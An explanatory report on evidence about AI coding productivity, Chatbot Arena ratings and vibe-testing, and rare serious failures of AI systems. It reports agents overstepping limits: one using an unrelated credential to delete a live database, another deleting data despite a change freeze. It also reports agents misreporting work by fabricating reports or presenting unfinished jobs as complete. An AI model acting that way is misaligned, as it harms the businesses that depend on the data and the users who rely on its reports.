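METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that METR's estimates are probably too low. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

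Developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing so that they could keep using AI. These refusals are also evidence, though the trial could not include them in its average. On their own, they show only that the developers valued AI, and developers in the first trial had kept using a tool that slowed them down. But developers in the second trial also held back particular tasks, and the first trial had shown that developers could judge which tasks suited AI best. The missing tasks therefore probably had larger time savings than the ones METR measured, though perhaps not as large as ten to one.

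### What technical workers reported in 2026

Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

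METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains that speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour instead of ten. She has worked ten times as fast. But if the chart is worth only two hours of her time, she would never have made it without AI, and AI has doubled the value of the hour she spent.

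Estimates based on what people produce with AI have the same weakness. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats the time saved on tasks given to an agent as a "soft upper bound" on the true gain. The research organisation Epoch AI likewise notes that engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

METR doubts that even the lower figures in its survey are accurate. Its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check the public work of only two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

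Looking back, respondents also gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, equivalent to producing the same value in 23% less time. The developers in METR's first trial had wrongly reported a time saving of about that size that spring. Most survey respondents did other kinds of work, so their answer could be right, but it gives no more reason for confidence than the developers' estimate did.

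### More code and fewer extra releases

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's impression of speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output, which he measured in pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

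AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. This gave their main estimate, a gain of 46%. Two other methods, which compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

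Colleagues later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which suggests that quality did not collapse. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so more faults could have gone unnoticed.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those started since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain could be chance. This fits METR's explanation that its first group of developers gained little because they worked on large, mature projects.

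The gains are smaller still by the time software reaches users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. For developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, they estimated these increases:

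| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the work that people still have to do. Suppose writing code makes up 35% of the work for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The release then takes 65% + 35%/2.8, or 77.5%, of the original time, so the developer can make only 29% more releases. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms, where reviews took longer after the firms adopted coding agents.

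When a programmer watches an agent write a day's code in ten minutes, she sees the part of her job that AI speeds up most. Her impression of that part may be accurate, but she would overestimate the speedup if she applied it to the whole job.

More releases do not necessarily mean more useful software, either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps in the first three months after release. They had little direct evidence of quality, and their data exclude most software companies write for internal use.

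### How much faster programmers are now

AI probably makes many programmers faster now, at least on the tasks they choose to give it. The second METR trial, the refusals to work without AI and the two studies of output all support this. The size of the gain over a whole job is much less certain. METR has not published another trial that compares work with and without AI, and the programmers who rely on AI most would be the hardest to recruit for one.

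METR has instead tried an experiment in which all participants use AI on the same assigned task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly gave them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that the newer model helped more on that task, but the experiment doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

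Anthropic, where programmers use AI heavily, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR (2026) calculated that this would make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive if each line of code was worth as much as before. That assumption is doubtful because, in the GitHub data, lines of code grew far more than releases did.

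METR later spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Depending on the analysis, the pace could be 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

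### How well programmers judge their own speed

Faster tools do not make people better at judging how much the tools speed them up. METR's own trial of early 2025 is the only study it knows of that compared a field experiment with survey answers from the same people on the same measure. The developers' estimates in that trial were wrong by about 40 percentage points. The second trial does not show whether developers' estimates have improved, because METR could not measure the true speed-up reliably enough to check them.

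People do not always overestimate their gains from AI. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with Copilot, and *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) notes that they underestimated their gains. But *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of research on coding assistants, found that studies were more positive about productivity when they reported their results less rigorously.

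A programmer who says in 2026 that AI makes her faster may therefore be right, but her report is weak evidence. Developers in the first trial, in early 2025, said the same when AI was slowing them down. If programmers would report a speed-up whether or not they got one, such a report has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Her opinion of which tasks AI helps with most deserves more weight, since the developers in that trial judged this fairly well.

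She could also run her own trial by forecasting how long each task will take, then flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI. If her tasks vary as much as those in METR's first trial, about 25 tasks would give her a good chance of detecting that AI halves her time, while detecting a 19% slowdown would take about 400. She would have to include the tasks she least wants to do without AI, which many of METR's developers refused to do.

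## Choosing a model by feel: personal prompts and public votes

A programmer can test whether AI saves her time by flipping a coin to decide when to use it, but most people are choosing which AI model to use. Many of them type in a few prompts of their own and pick the model whose answers they like. Itzhak and colleagues define this habit, vibe-testing, as judging a model by direct interaction, using one's own prompts and criteria.

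### What people do when they vibe-test

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, and 82% had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered a question about benchmarks, 86% had come across a model that felt significantly better or worse than its scores suggested, though that figure includes anyone who had found even one such model in several years. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how closely their impressions matched published results, respondents gave an average of about 4.3, and half chose 5 or 6.

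The most common methods were trying tasks from one's own work (73%) and comparing answers from different models (65%). Only 39% reran a prompt to see whether the answer changed. About half improvised their tests each time, which makes it hard to compare this month's model with last month's.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They found that people adapt both what they test and how they judge the answers. One reviewer asked for an explanation that used cooking to reach a non-technical audience, then judged the answers by how clear and familiar they felt. A lawyer might paste in a contract and care most about how cautious the answers are. Itzhak and colleagues picked the comparisons for variety, so the collection can't show how common each habit is.

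### Rewriting a benchmark for different users

To find out whether these choices change which model wins, Itzhak and colleagues automated them. They took 100 short Python problems from the MBPP+ benchmark and invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. GPT-5.1 then rewrote each problem as each user might ask it.

One problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. The beginner's version also includes requests for a plain explanation before each block of code and some small experiments to try. In the advanced developer's version, the request is for the code and a very brief note.

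Two models answered each version, and AI judges decided which answer would suit that user better. A correct answer automatically beat an incorrect one. In one match, GPT-5.1 faced GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download:

| Invented user | GPT-5.1's win rate, original prompts | Neutral rewrites | Prompts rewritten for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
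| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Neutral rewrites made little difference, so rewording alone doesn't explain the change. Nor does length alone, since adding one to three words to the beginner's prompts, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised GPT-5.1's win rate from 3% to 16%.

This is probably because the two models answer differently by default. GPT-5.1 often gives a short solution unless the user asks for more, while GPT-OSS-20B tends to explain its answer as a tutor would. A judge who has a beginner in mind prefers the explanation. But when the beginner asks for one, GPT-5.1 explains its answer too, and the judge can then consider its other strengths.

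The judges saw a large difference in how well the two models' answers suited each user, but little of it came from correctness. When Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, about 94% of the comparisons on the original prompts were ties, so a score for correctness would have put the models almost level.

The rewrites mostly preserved the task. The models that Itzhak and colleagues checked solved 87% of the problems in both the original and the rewritten form. In 20 cases where a model did not solve both forms, the researchers confirmed by hand that the task was the same.

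The AI judges are the weakest part of the experiment. Six graduate students judged a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts but 50% of the time on the rewritten ones, where they agreed with one another only 40% of the time. The sample included just eight comparisons on rewritten prompts, and some students admitted skimming the longer answers. The students' judgements therefore support the results for the original prompts, but not yet the large shifts in the last column.

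GPT-5.1 also wrote the new prompts and helped judge its own answers. Without the votes of the competing models, its win rate with the beginner's prompts was 72%. When Qwen3-32B rewrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, GPT-5.1's win rate was 40%, still far above the 4% for the original prompts. In a match between two sizes of Qwen3, rewriting for the beginner changed nothing. The experiment shows that a user's way of asking can change AI judges' preferences between models, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often real users would change their minds.

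### Why benchmark scores and daily use diverge

Benchmarks can also mislead because many publish their questions, which can then end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of new problems but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. It will score 68%, which is higher than a user with new problems should expect.

Some organisations keep their questions secret to prevent this. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of such private evaluations. One drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes.

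A developer can also tune a model to a type of test without seeing the exact questions. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained a model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. A user whose prompts look nothing like Arena's should not expect a gain that large.

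Even a score obtained honestly may come from tasks unlike the user's own. The programmer Edward Yang's *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark* examines the three coding tests Google used to advertise Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two used problems from programming contests and teaching exercises, and the third used bug fixes in existing projects. Someone who mostly builds new web pages would learn little from any of them.

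Finally, the same model can answer the same question differently inside a chat product than in a benchmark test. Researchers usually send benchmark questions one at a time to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, but ChatGPT may draw on what it has stored about the user, and Gemini on the user's search history. To compare the two situations, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers, and sent the same prompts directly to the underlying models.

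When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time in users' accounts. On one medical question with four options, the models gave each option as the answer to at least one user. Wang and colleagues chose benchmark questions because their answers were unstable, so these cases don't show how often accounts change an answer.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues ran 514 benchmark questions for ten simulated users, adding an invented profile or some past conversations each time. Scores varied between users by about as much as the 3.7-percentage-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini, when given past conversations, produced at least one answer that it had not given in ten ordinary runs. Ten more ordinary runs would also have produced some new answers by chance,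 so personal history may not account for the whole 23%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between accounts and direct access to personalisation. Chat products also add their own standing instructions, and the comparison with real users doesn't separate the two effects. The cause hardly matters to a user, because her own record comes from the product with her history and settings. That is an advantage over a benchmark, but it also means a colleague's favourite model may behave differently in her account.

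### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, pools the vibe tests of many people. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Hiding the names prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote. The journalist Benj Edwards, in a passage quoted by Willison, called this approach "vibemarking" and preferred it to conventional benchmarks.

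A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models with equal ratings should each win half their matches against each other, and a model rated 70 points above its opponent should win 60%.

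Gaps between leading models are often much smaller. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the site's ranking software, OpenAI's o3 was rated 1,079 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,061. Under the rating formula, this gap means a win rate of 52.6% for o3. Votes can establish that such a gap is real, but a user who chose the lower-rated model would prefer its answer almost as often as the other model's.

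An average across voters may also represent none of them. In the experiment by Itzhak and colleagues, GPT-5.1's win rate on the original prompts averaged 26% across the four invented users, which is far too low for the advanced developer and far too high for the others. If real users differ this much, an advanced developer would learn more from five comparisons of her own than from a million votes by other people.

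### Llama 4 and private testing

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and Arena users questioned the result for one of them, Maverick. The version on the site differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the tested version "to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of the disputed match results, added the downloadable version to the site and promised to update its rules.

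Singh and colleagues then found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before the launch. They analysed data on two million matches and 243 models, and concluded that Arena had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this interest.

Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model overstates its quality, even if all the versions are equally good. After 1,000 votes against similar opponents, chance error in a rating is typically about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would therefore be rated about 22 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in LMArena's example.

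Arena replied that this selection bias "vanishes rapidly", which is true of the part caused by luck. If the chosen version received another 3,000 votes after its release, the 22 extra points would shrink to five or six. But if the versions differ in style, the company will tend to choose the one voters enjoy most, and voters will keep enjoying it. If a user wants accuracy, more votes can't correct a rating that measures enjoyment, just as a larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI with its flattering update.

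Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. They also found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts and old opponents, so it becomes harder to compare with newer models.

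Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses some of these problems. If a company tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If a company gives Arena's users early access to a model and then releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test.

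However, companies may still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw any they don't like. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time, but the policy does neither. A preliminary score therefore deserves some suspicion, though less once it includes many later votes.

### Style in votes and Arena's other changes

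Voters respond to an answer's length, formatting and tone as well as its content. LMArena describes statistical methods for separating these influences, which it calls style and sentiment control. Such a method adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (difference in style)

The computer estimates γ from all the votes. If longer answers tend to beat shorter ones whichever model wrote them, γ accounts for that advantage, so a model can't raise its adjusted rating just by writing more.

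This correction is sensible for someone who finds padding irritating. But a beginner may prefer a longer answer because it explains the code, and the correction would remove part of what she values. It also can't account for a feature nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style had different effects for answers based on web searches, so in August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction by default to its leaderboard for those answers.

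Arena has found other biases in its votes. In May 2026 it began counting votes from matches it had inserted into ordinary chats. In these matches, voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both biases. It also removes votes from people with statistically odd voting patterns, and conversations in which someone tries to make a model reveal its name.

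Votes on pairs of answers work poorly for agents, because an agent may work for an hour and produce a folder of files. In June 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard for agents that assigns models to users at random and records what happens. The first version combined five measures, including whether users approved the result, whether they praised it or complained about it, and whether the agent followed corrections.

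The new measures also had faults. One gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes received no credit. Arena changed this in September 2026. In October it fixed a similar fault in a measure of how quickly agents recovered from failed commands. That measure had ignored every session in which no command failed.

### Personal test sets

A user can avoid many of these problems by keeping a fixed set of her own tasks. Yang recommends saving a task whenever a leading model fails it, along with an automatic way to check the answer. He took the idea from the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who turned his own conversations with models into nearly 100 tests. Yang can run his set on each new model for a few dollars, or use it to test whether a change to his instructions helps.

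Saving the tasks that a model fails produces a set of useful difficulty. As Kaur's calculation showed, one task that separates good models from poor ones is as informative as many that both can do. But this method also biases the set against the model whose failures were saved.

Suppose two models each solve any task 80% of the time, and Yang saves 30 tasks that the old one failed. The new model will solve about 24 of them, so compared with the old model's recorded failures it seems to win 24 to 0, although the models are equally good. If the old model failed by chance, he can remove the bias by running both models again. But if the old model always fails those particular tasks, and the new one always fails a different fifth of his work, even fresh runs will favour the new model. He would then need to add randomly chosen tasks, including some the old model solved. The original 30 tasks are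 fairer for comparing two new models, because he used neither to select them.

In the best-known personal test, Willison asks each model to write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. Anyone can see whether the wheels are round and the bird is on the saddle. He explains in *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles* that he had counted 30 significant new models in six months and no longer found benchmarks and leaderboards satisfying.

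Willison's pelican test was always partly a joke, and one drawing can't rank two models for other work. Willison (2026) reported in his newsletter that in April 2026, a Qwen model running on his laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's new flagship. Even if people preferred Opus's drawings 70% of the time, a single comparison would still favor Qwen's 30% of the time. Either drawing would also be of little use to a programmer choosing a model for database work.

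A famous personal test can also attract the tuning that spoils public benchmarks. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that he would catch a company that trained for his prompt by trying other animals on other vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, did this systematically by having seven models draw each of eight animals on each of six vehicles three times. An AI judge scored the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5.

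The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations. After allowing for the difficulty of each animal and vehicle, Castillo found no model that drew this combination significantly better than expected. His margins of error were about 0.6 points, so he could have missed a modest amount of special training. He also could not detect whether a company had trained its model to draw everything better, which would be a real improvement. Most users can avoid this problem by not publishing their tests.

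### How many comparisons a preference needs

Suppose the office administrator wants to choose between two models for summarising emails from suppliers. For each comparison, she gives both models the same email, has a colleague hide their names and shuffle the order, and picks the better summary. If she has no preference, each model should win about half the time. She wants to know how many comparisons it would take to detect that she truly prefers one model's summaries 60% of the time.

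By the usual standard, she should have an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of comparisons is roughly

n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number falls quickly for stronger preferences:

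| True preference for one model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52.6% (o3 over Gemini 2.5 Flash) | About 2,900 |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | About 190 |
| 70% | About 47 |
| 80% | About 20 |

If she stops after 20 comparisons, one model must win at least 15 to meet the 5% standard. A model that she truly prefers 60% of the time would win that many in only about 13% of such tests. Its most likely result is 12 wins to 8, which is only 1.5 times as likely under a 60% preference as under no preference. A result of 120 wins to 80 would be 56 times as likely.

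She should use a different email for each comparison and decide in advance how many comparisons to make. If she checks the score after each one and stops as soon as one model is far enough ahead, she will find a difference between equally good models far more than 5% of the time. Ties don't count towards the total, but many ties would suggest that she could buy the cheaper model.

Twenty comparisons are still worth making, because they will usually reveal a strong preference, and missing a weak one matters less. If neither model is clearly ahead after 20, she loses little by choosing on price or speed, at least for the typical summary.

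### Why comparisons miss rare failures

She would learn much less about serious mistakes from her 200 comparisons. Suppose model A writes the better summary 60% of the time but invents a payment deadline once in 500 summaries, while model B does so once in 5,000. Model A has a 67% chance of inventing no deadlines during the test. If it does invent one and she notices, it loses one comparison out of 200, the same as it would for a clumsy sentence.

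More votes would not solve this. On Arena, a failure in one answer out of 500 would lower a model's rating by less than one point, even if every voter spotted it. A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how bad the other one was, so a slightly dull answer counts the same as one that could have gotten the voter fired.

Typical quality can also improve faster than reliability. Normal Tech's *New Paper* reports that, across 14 models and two benchmarks, nearly two years of rapid progress in ability brought only modest gains in reliability. In Princeton's results, the most recent models broke rules much less often overall, but severe violations persisted, and wrong charges and refunds were still the most common kind.

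The administrator could test for a particular failure directly, for example with 200 emails that mention a payment but give no deadline. A model that tends to invent deadlines should do it far more often on these than on ordinary emails. The result could show which model is more prone to the mistake, but not how often the mistake would happen in daily use.

Companies can instead search for failures in large numbers of real sessions. In October 2026 Arena published an index that counts failures, such as deleting files without permission, in 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. That is about 3,300 sessions per model if Arena divided them evenly. By the rule of three, a model that never deleted files without permission in those sessions could still do so as often as once in 1,100 sessions.

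Some failures even make an answer more attractive. Arena found that agents occasionally "bluff", its term for leaving part of a job undone and presenting the result as complete. Someone quickly comparing two reports may well prefer the one presented as complete to one with an acknowledged gap.

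## Invented court citations and deleted data: rare serious failures in office work

Side-by-side comparisons miss some serious mistakes that have reached courts and businesses. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, which lawyers then cite to judges. AI agents sometimes delete data that a business depends on. Many users never see either failure, so their own experience gives them little reason to worry. News reports can make these failures seem more common than they are, because they don't count the uses that went well.

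### Citations to cases that do not exist

In 2026 a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a nonexistent precedent in England's High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes the Guardian's report that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory". Search engines now often put an AI answer above the ordinary results, so a lawyer can pick up an invented case without deciding to trust an AI system.

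The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents, according to Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases*. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and their opponents questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted apparent copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had defended the cases instead of correcting the record.

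Asking the same system for proof is therefore a poor check, since a model that invents a case can also invent its text. Looking up the case name in a legal database is better, but it does not catch every error. For a British tribunal decision of November 2025, Charlotin lists one invented case and four real ones that the lawyer misrepresented. A search would find all four real cases, and only someone who read the judgments would see that they were misrepresented.

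### Why an unchecked answer is not an observed success

An invented citation looks like a real one, with two parties, a court and a year. A lawyer who doesn't look it up has the same experience whether it is real or invented, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer adds no evidence about reliability to her personal record. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes a failure from the "oracle", the procedure for deciding whether a failure occurred. A lawyer whose oracle is her own sense of whether a citation looks right will miss most invented ones.

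Suppose she has received 500 answers from an AI research tool, and none has caused trouble. She looked up the citations in 20 of them, chosen at random, and all were correct. If she counted all 500 answers as successes, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on the share with a bad citation. But she has observed only 20 successes, and the bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

At that rate, about 67 of the 480 unchecked answers would contain a bad citation. More checking would lower the bound quickly:

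| Answers checked, all correct | Upper bound on the failure rate | Bad answers among the unchecked ones, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 67 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 21 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 12 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 4 |
| 500 | 0.6% | None left unchecked |

The bound depends on her choosing at random which answers to check. If she checked only answers in her own field, where she already knew the cases, the bound would not cover her questions about unfamiliar law, where she probably needs the tool most.

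Errors in legal research tools have sometimes been common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a Stanford study, first released in 2024, which found that tools from the major legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Social Science Space mentions another paper that reported a rate of 58%, counting wrong authors and wrong outcomes as well as nonexistent cases. These figures measure how older systems performed on the researchers' test questions, so they are a poor guide to a tool of late 2026.

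They do show how people can miss a common fault when they don't check the answers. If the lawyer's tool had been wrong 17% of the time, she would have had only a 2% chance of finding no error in 20 checked answers. Her checks are good evidence that her tool is better than the ones in the study, at least on her questions. A colleague who never checked could have used one of the older tools for months without trouble, because he would learn of an error only if an opponent or a judge looked up the case.

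### Agents that delete data

The owner of a deleted database usually finds out quickly, so an owner who has noticed no deletions in 500 sessions with an agent can reasonably count them all as successes. But those sessions are weak evidence of the agent's reliability if it never faced the circumstances that lead to a deletion.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When a login credential didn't match, it looked for another and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete data at Railway, which hosted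 PocketOS.

The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people came to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane also asked the agent for an explanation, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. He calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence about the cause of the deletion, since a model can write a plausible explanation for almost any series of actions.

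Railway's account differs on some points. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered all the data. Railway's website already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that deleted volumes immediately. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit a credential's powers. Railway says it did, but admits that users could easily end up with a more powerful credential than they needed.

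Crane would have learned little about this risk from sessions that went smoothly. The loss required a failed login, access to a powerful credential, a service that deleted data without confirmation, and backups stored in the same place as the data. If that combination comes up once in 5,000 sessions, someone who has run 500 sessions has a 90% chance of never having seen it.

Having a person watch the agent doesn't always help. The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update one website when the agent deleted the live version of another, including years of course data. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to distinguish duplicates from the real system. The agent had said it would run a command that removes everything built with Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. Grigorev recalls in *How I Dropped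 Our Production Database* that this "looked logical", so he let it go ahead without checking which system the command would act on.

Other users see smaller faults before a serious failure. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, which he called "more addictive than any video game I've ever played". By the fourth day, Gizmodo reports, the agent had invented people, produced fake reports and begun to overwrite real data with false entries. According to Fortune (2025), it later deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The earlier faults were near misses, like the eroded seals on the space shuttle, and were good evidence that the agent would alter data without permission.

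### Lists of failures without a count of uses

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in 2025 because he wanted to know whether hallucinations in court were really a problem. It has grown fast:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the last from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The total rose almost sixteenfold in under 18 months. More people were using AI systems, judges had learned what to look for, and Charlotin was receiving tips and searching automatically, so the rise doesn't show that the systems became sixteen times as likely to invent a case. He told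 Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

New cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models, but part of it may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each case, about 940 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026, yet the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. About 250 older cases must therefore have been added late, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

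We can't calculate a failure rate from this count because nobody knows how many court documents people wrote with AI. The database lists 1,273 cases from the first three quarters of 2026. If people wrote one million such documents in that time, the rate would be 0.13%, and with ten million it would be 0.013%. The database includes only cases in which a court addressed the problem. If courts caught one in ten, the true rates would be ten times higher. Under these assumptions, the rate could be anywhere from 0.013% to 1.3%.

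Counts of these cases differ by source. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). By late October, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 across the whole United Kingdom, including suspected cases.

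Comparisons between groups have the same gap. Willison quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who found that people without lawyers account for most of the American cases. People who submitted invented material had most often used chatbots, according to Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). These people and tools may account for most of the AI use, so neither finding shows that they make more errors per document.

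Crane makes a similar leap about agents. He lists several earlier incidents with Cursor, including one in which an agent ran commands after the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and concludes that "the pattern is clear". The incidents show that Cursor's safeguards can fail, but a product that failed only once in a million sessions would still produce about ten such failures in ten million sessions. These failures also seem more common than they are because they are easy to recall.

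An incident list can also preserve an early version of events. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, records "significant data loss", although Railway says it recovered all the data.

Software engineers ran into this problem long before language models. Zhao describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period. A product with many known faults can therefore be more reliable than one with few. Lists of faults are most useful for showing how failures happen, so that other users can guard against them.

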